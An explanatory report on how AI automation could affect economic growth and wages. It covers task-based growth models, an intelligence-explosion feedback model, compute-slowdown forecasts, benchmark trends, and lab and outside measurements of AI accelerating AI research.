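Erdil and Besiroglu consider Hanson's mechanism as one of several objections to explosive growth, which they define as world output rising to at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. The objection is that full automation could take so long that no single year brings explosive growth. For example, a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only about 12% a year.

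They call this objection coherent but think it unlikely to hold, partly because of the limited range of task difficulty. In the studies they reviewed, the largest plausible gap in training compute between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation was about ten orders of magnitude. They expect growth in spending, better chips and better algorithms to close even that gap within 30 to 40 years.

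Their other reason would apply even if automation took much longer. When tasks depend on one another, automating the last ones removes the last limits on production. If machines took over 1% of today's tasks every year, growth would therefore be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end.

How fast growth becomes depends on what displaced workers do and how much machines can produce. Suppose ε is 0.5, machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year, and they produce 100 times the original amount of each task they take over. The table shows output relative to its starting level and how much output grows over the following year.

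| Automated share | Output, workers can't move | Growth in next year | Output, workers move | Growth in next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 3.9 | 4% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% | 53 | 10% |
| 97% | 25 | 33% | 94 | 4% |
| 99% | 50 | 99% | 100 | about 0% |

If one percentage point of tasks is automated each year and workers can't move between tasks, growth is explosive in the last three years before full automation, and automating the final 1% of tasks doubles output. If workers can move, much of the gain comes earlier, and growth peaks at about 10% a year. Workers move into the remaining tasks until those tasks are almost as plentiful as the automated ones, so automating them adds little. If three percentage points of tasks were automated each year, growth would peak above 30% a year even with mobile workers.

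A constant pace of automation can therefore lead to explosive growth, but it doesn't have to. The argument is strongest if displaced workers struggle to change jobs, if automation is fairly fast, or if machine output is practically unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge the last condition. If AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation can't raise output more than tenfold. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

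That limit would not last if the economy could keep building digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching a human brain costs about $15,000, based on Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If AI could fully replace people at that price, an economy that saved and reinvested at least 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year, even without new technology. If matching a brain took ten times as much computation, which is also within Carlsmith's plausible range, growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 prices. They note that the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, but they leave out the cost of robot bodies.

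A slow outcome also depends on conditions, such as people keeping a large share of essential tasks for a long time. This might happen if, perhaps, AI systems are too unreliable to work unsupervised. If a quarter of tasks stayed human and ε was about a third, unlimited machine output would raise total output only eightfold, or about 11% a year over 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such values could prevent explosive growth, though they consider both unfavourable. They also think regulation, energy and land are unlikely to prevent it, and give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

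In a working paper with the same title as the slides, Jones writes that growth will not accelerate until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Both sides thus expect the largest effects to come late. They disagree mainly about how long people will remain essential, and economic data from early in the process cannot settle that.

### What happens to wages?

Wages can fall while output rises quickly. Korinek and Suh show this in a model where machines and people are equally good at every automated task and only people can do the others. While workers are scarce compared with machines, they concentrate on the human tasks and earn more than a machine doing the same amount of work. Once enough tasks are automated, there are too many workers for the tasks that remain. Some must compete with machines for automated tasks, and all wages fall to what a machine earns.

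With K as the amount of work machines can do, counted in workers, and L as the number of people, the change comes when:

automated share = K / (K + L)

Suppose that machines can do the work of four people for every worker in the economy, and that ε is 0.5. Wages rise to about 2.6 times their level without automation when 55% of tasks are automated. They then fall, and are back to their original level when 80% of tasks are automated, although output has grown fivefold. If the economy had built enough machines by then to do the work of nine people per worker, wages would be 3.2 times their original level.

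Wages therefore depend on what Korinek and Suh describe as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation makes workers less scarce, while more capital makes them scarcer. Steady automation gives the economy more time to build machines, which is one reason slow automation is better for wages than a burst.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual case, people never run out of tasks to do and wages rise indefinitely. Two others limit how difficult human tasks can be, on the grounds that the brain's computing ability is finite. Machines take over every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other. In both, growth reaches about ten times its business-as-usual rate, especially in the five-year case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

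The last scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail, as might happen if AI quickly automated cognitive work while other work remained difficult to automate. Wages collapse after the burst because workers are suddenly plentiful relative to capital. They recover once the economy has accumulated enough capital to make workers scarce again, and then rise with output. Such a burst could hurt a generation of workers without permanently lowering wages.

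Whether wages recover in the long run depends on the upper tail of task difficulty, which current data barely cover. Korinek and Suh prove that wages can rise forever if enough very difficult tasks remain, but eventually collapse if the tail is too thin. If all tasks are automated, wages collapse however much people save, because a worker can then earn no more than a machine that does the same job.

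Something similar can happen within a single occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks. Jones argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay by making the other 25% more valuable, while automating all of them lowers pay, as may happen to Uber drivers. One group's wages can therefore fall long before average wages do.

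Korinek and Suh find a similar divide when they allow workers to differ in skill. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more, while most people's labour loses much of its value. Fixed resources, such as minerals, could make this worse by limiting growth and reducing wages. Slowing automation could raise wages substantially, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even after machines can do them. If there were enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising.

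## Could AI that does AI research end the steady trend?

Hanson assumes that compute grows at a constant rate, g. But part of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms, which people have to discover. If AI takes over some of that research, g could rise as automation advances, though it could also fall if companies stop increasing their spending on chips. The yearly gain in the automated share is proportional to g, so either change would end the steady trend even if tasks were spread evenly.

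A modest speedup in AI research would speed up automation only modestly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that better algorithms multiply the value of training compute by about 3.5 a year. Training compute itself has grown about 4.5-fold a year. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.27 and 1.50. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow 46% faster, and automation would speed up by the same proportion.

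A much larger change requires a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. But ideas tend to get harder to find, which counteracts the loop. Once researchers have made the easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data, each further gain takes more work.

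### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, examines when the feedback loop of AI doing AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. Tadepalli keeps the number of human researchers and compute fixed, so any acceleration must come from software.

In this model, AI can improve research in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the available compute gives the size of the AI workforce, measured in human researchers. As in the growth models described earlier, the tasks are complements. Two limits follow:

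research output ≤ human researchers + AI workforce

research output ≤ human researchers × (1 − capability)^(−1/(1−ε))

The second limit is the earlier ceiling on economic output, applied to research. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution, ε, of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks in a laboratory with 100 human researchers, even an unlimited AI workforce raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. Raising output further requires more capable AI. If AI can do 90% of the tasks but the compute supports an AI workforce equal to only 100 people, output can at most double, and the laboratory needs more efficient AI to go beyond that.

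Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each round of research adds to the next. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability return is the same measure for the second limit. A return above 1 means that each doubling of research yields more than enough improvement to produce the next. Progress speeds up without limit only if both returns exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines the pace. This can happen even though people always keep some research tasks in the model, because their share can shrink fast enough to stop holding research back.

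### From time horizons to a removal rate

No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the growth of capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the hours of research work have a Pareto tail. With such a tail, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals gives a constant removal rate:

removal rate = k × growth rate of the horizon

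With a Pareto index, k, of 1.31 and one doubling every 131 days, people would lose 92% of their remaining research work in a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate for the past US economy was 1.7% a year. Automation can therefore be steady in the Pareto sense and still be very fast.

Part of the horizon's growth comes from more training compute, which the model holds fixed. Using estimates from Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software (range 31% to 71%). At 46%, software alone would remove about 69% of the remaining human work each year.

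He compares these rates with the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, which has been about 2.4-fold a year:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of staff

capability return = removal rate / ((1 − ε) × growth rate of staff)

All the rates here are continuous, so a yearly loss of 69% counts as a rate of 1.16. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than staff. Tadepalli also calculated both returns for 200,000 random combinations of plausible input values to allow for uncertainty.

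| Return | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulated cases above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli drew cases from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and progress accelerates without limit in 49% of them. He warns that this share is not the probability of such an explosion, and he thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. A more robust result is that efficiency is the smaller return in 80% of the cases.

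### How firm is the efficiency estimate?

The central estimate of 1.07 averages four very different measurements. The one closest to what the model needs is the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. On its own, it would give an efficiency return of 1.36. Measurements of training efficiency would give 1.15 for language models and 1.07 for computer vision.

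The fourth, from a study that retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, would give only about 0.1. Most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute, and only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. This is a serious problem for an explosion with fixed compute, because laboratories could no longer make their innovations more valuable by scaling up. Tadepalli gives this measurement a weight of one sixth. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

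The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so its AI workforce never has to wait to test its ideas and code. Tadepalli calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Counting its growth as part of past research effort raises the growth rate of research inputs from 0.86 to 1.15, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.80. His simulations allow for values this high, but not for the limit that a fixed supply of compute would put on future experiments.

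How much that limit matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. In the two estimates Tadepalli cites, researchers can easily replace compute if all research compute counts equally (an elasticity of substitution of 2.58), but can't replace it at all if only experiments at the scale of the largest models count. Other omissions could make an explosion more likely. The model has no period of full automation, and it would treat AI that chose research directions much better than any human as only more efficient at that one task.

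#### An explosion could start slowly

If the return is as close to 1 as the central estimate, even an explosion would look like a steady trend for years. Suppose cumulative research initially doubles once a year and the model's long-run equation holds from the start. With a return of 1.07, the pace of progress would be 17% higher after three years, twice as high after ten, and infinite after about 21. With a return of 0.9, it would be 17% lower after three years. A sudden break would require a return well above 1, such as a return of 2, which would double the pace in under nine months.

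### What if growth in compute slows?

Whitfill and colleagues study the opposite risk to the trend. METR's time horizon and the compute that AI companies use for research have both grown exponentially, and they ask what would happen to the first if the second slowed. Their model has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, and ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute.
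3. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to that rate too.

Compute therefore contributes more to the horizon's growth than its direct share. Larger training runs directly account for about 54% of that growth, and software accounts for the other 46%, which is Tadepalli's figure. But in this model software's contribution also depends on compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for a growing human staff that also improves algorithms, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

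To test the first step, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a straight line fitted time horizon against training compute well over about four powers of ten. Ten times as much compute made the horizon nearly three times as long. But they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the trend bent slightly downwards at the top.

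One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A horizon of one month at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the downward bend is real, the delays are longer still.

The dates are outdated because Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of about seven months, and horizons have since grown faster. Their central point, which doesn't depend on the dates, is that exponential growth in spending can't continue forever and automation would slow as that growth slowed. In the earlier example with a spread of 7 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, halving g would lower the peak gain from 8.6 to 4.3 percentage points a year.

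In their main model, they assume that neither people nor AI systems limit the rate of algorithmic progress, which rules out a software explosion. Tadepalli simplifies in nearly the opposite way, by letting AI workers speed up research and ignoring experiments. The disagreement is about whether a laboratory with vastly more capable workers, but the same number of chips, would get much more research done.

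The two changes could also cancel out. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress while growth in training compute fell from 4.5-fold to about 1.3-fold a year, effective compute would grow as fast as before, but more of the growth would come from algorithms.

### Has AI progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Time horizons doubled about 2.8 times a year over much of that period, so each doubling corresponds to roughly five points. A straight line on this index is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can do.

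In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. A line through the record scores up to June 2026 reaches about 168 by November, so the new model was about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend. Hong reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the index, so an error in one model's score is less likely to explain the gap.

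This is the clearest public sign of acceleration so far, but it covers a short period. The 90% range for a leading model's score typically extends about three points in each direction. The jump also followed a pause. No model released in July beat Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, which left the record slightly below the trend line. The rate is about 27 points a year when measured from June and about 17 when measured from September 2024.

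The index is also limited to the available benchmarks, so its acceleration may not reflect faster progress on real work. The two leading models were among those that fell short on real work in Hong's test. The index can't show why scores rose, either. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. AI systems did very little of the laboratories' research at that time, so a new training method can produce a break in the trend without any feedback loop.

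### What the laboratories measure

Evidence from inside AI laboratories bears more directly on the feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

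Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose in a nearly straight line while AI was taking over most of this coding. Writing code may not have been the main bottleneck. If it takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, their total output rises only about 1.8-fold. Anthropic describes this effect in its own work, where human review of code has become a bottleneck. Alternatively, AI may have sped up research, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

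Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The company believes the true gain was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Tests of models' research skill give mixed evidence. In one, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. However, the goal is fixed in advance, and the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was.

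Anthropic also tested models' judgment. It took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful next step and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at correcting poor choices, but this doesn't show that they can direct research as well as people do.

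In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader approach, tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their compute. For the first measure, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. Campbell (2026) reports the result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

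The 26% figure is well below what time horizons would suggest. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, the 12-hour horizon that METR measured in February 2026 would already cover about 82% of research hours. "Leading" work is a stricter standard than being able to do the work, but the gap is another reason to doubt that METR's horizon applies directly to everyday research. The 26% could also be too low. If the weights follow current staff time, work that AI has taken over completely counts for little, much as automated tasks drop out of the O*NET ratings. A single figure also can't show whether the share is growing faster or slower than before.

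In November 2026, the outside evaluator METR estimated the overall speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on extensive access to the company's private data. The news agency AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

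A doubling of speed in one year is much faster than the gradual start that a return of 1.07 would produce. But a company's development can also speed up because it has more staff and compute, and Tadepalli's condition concerns what happens when both are fixed. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also uncertain how to combine it.
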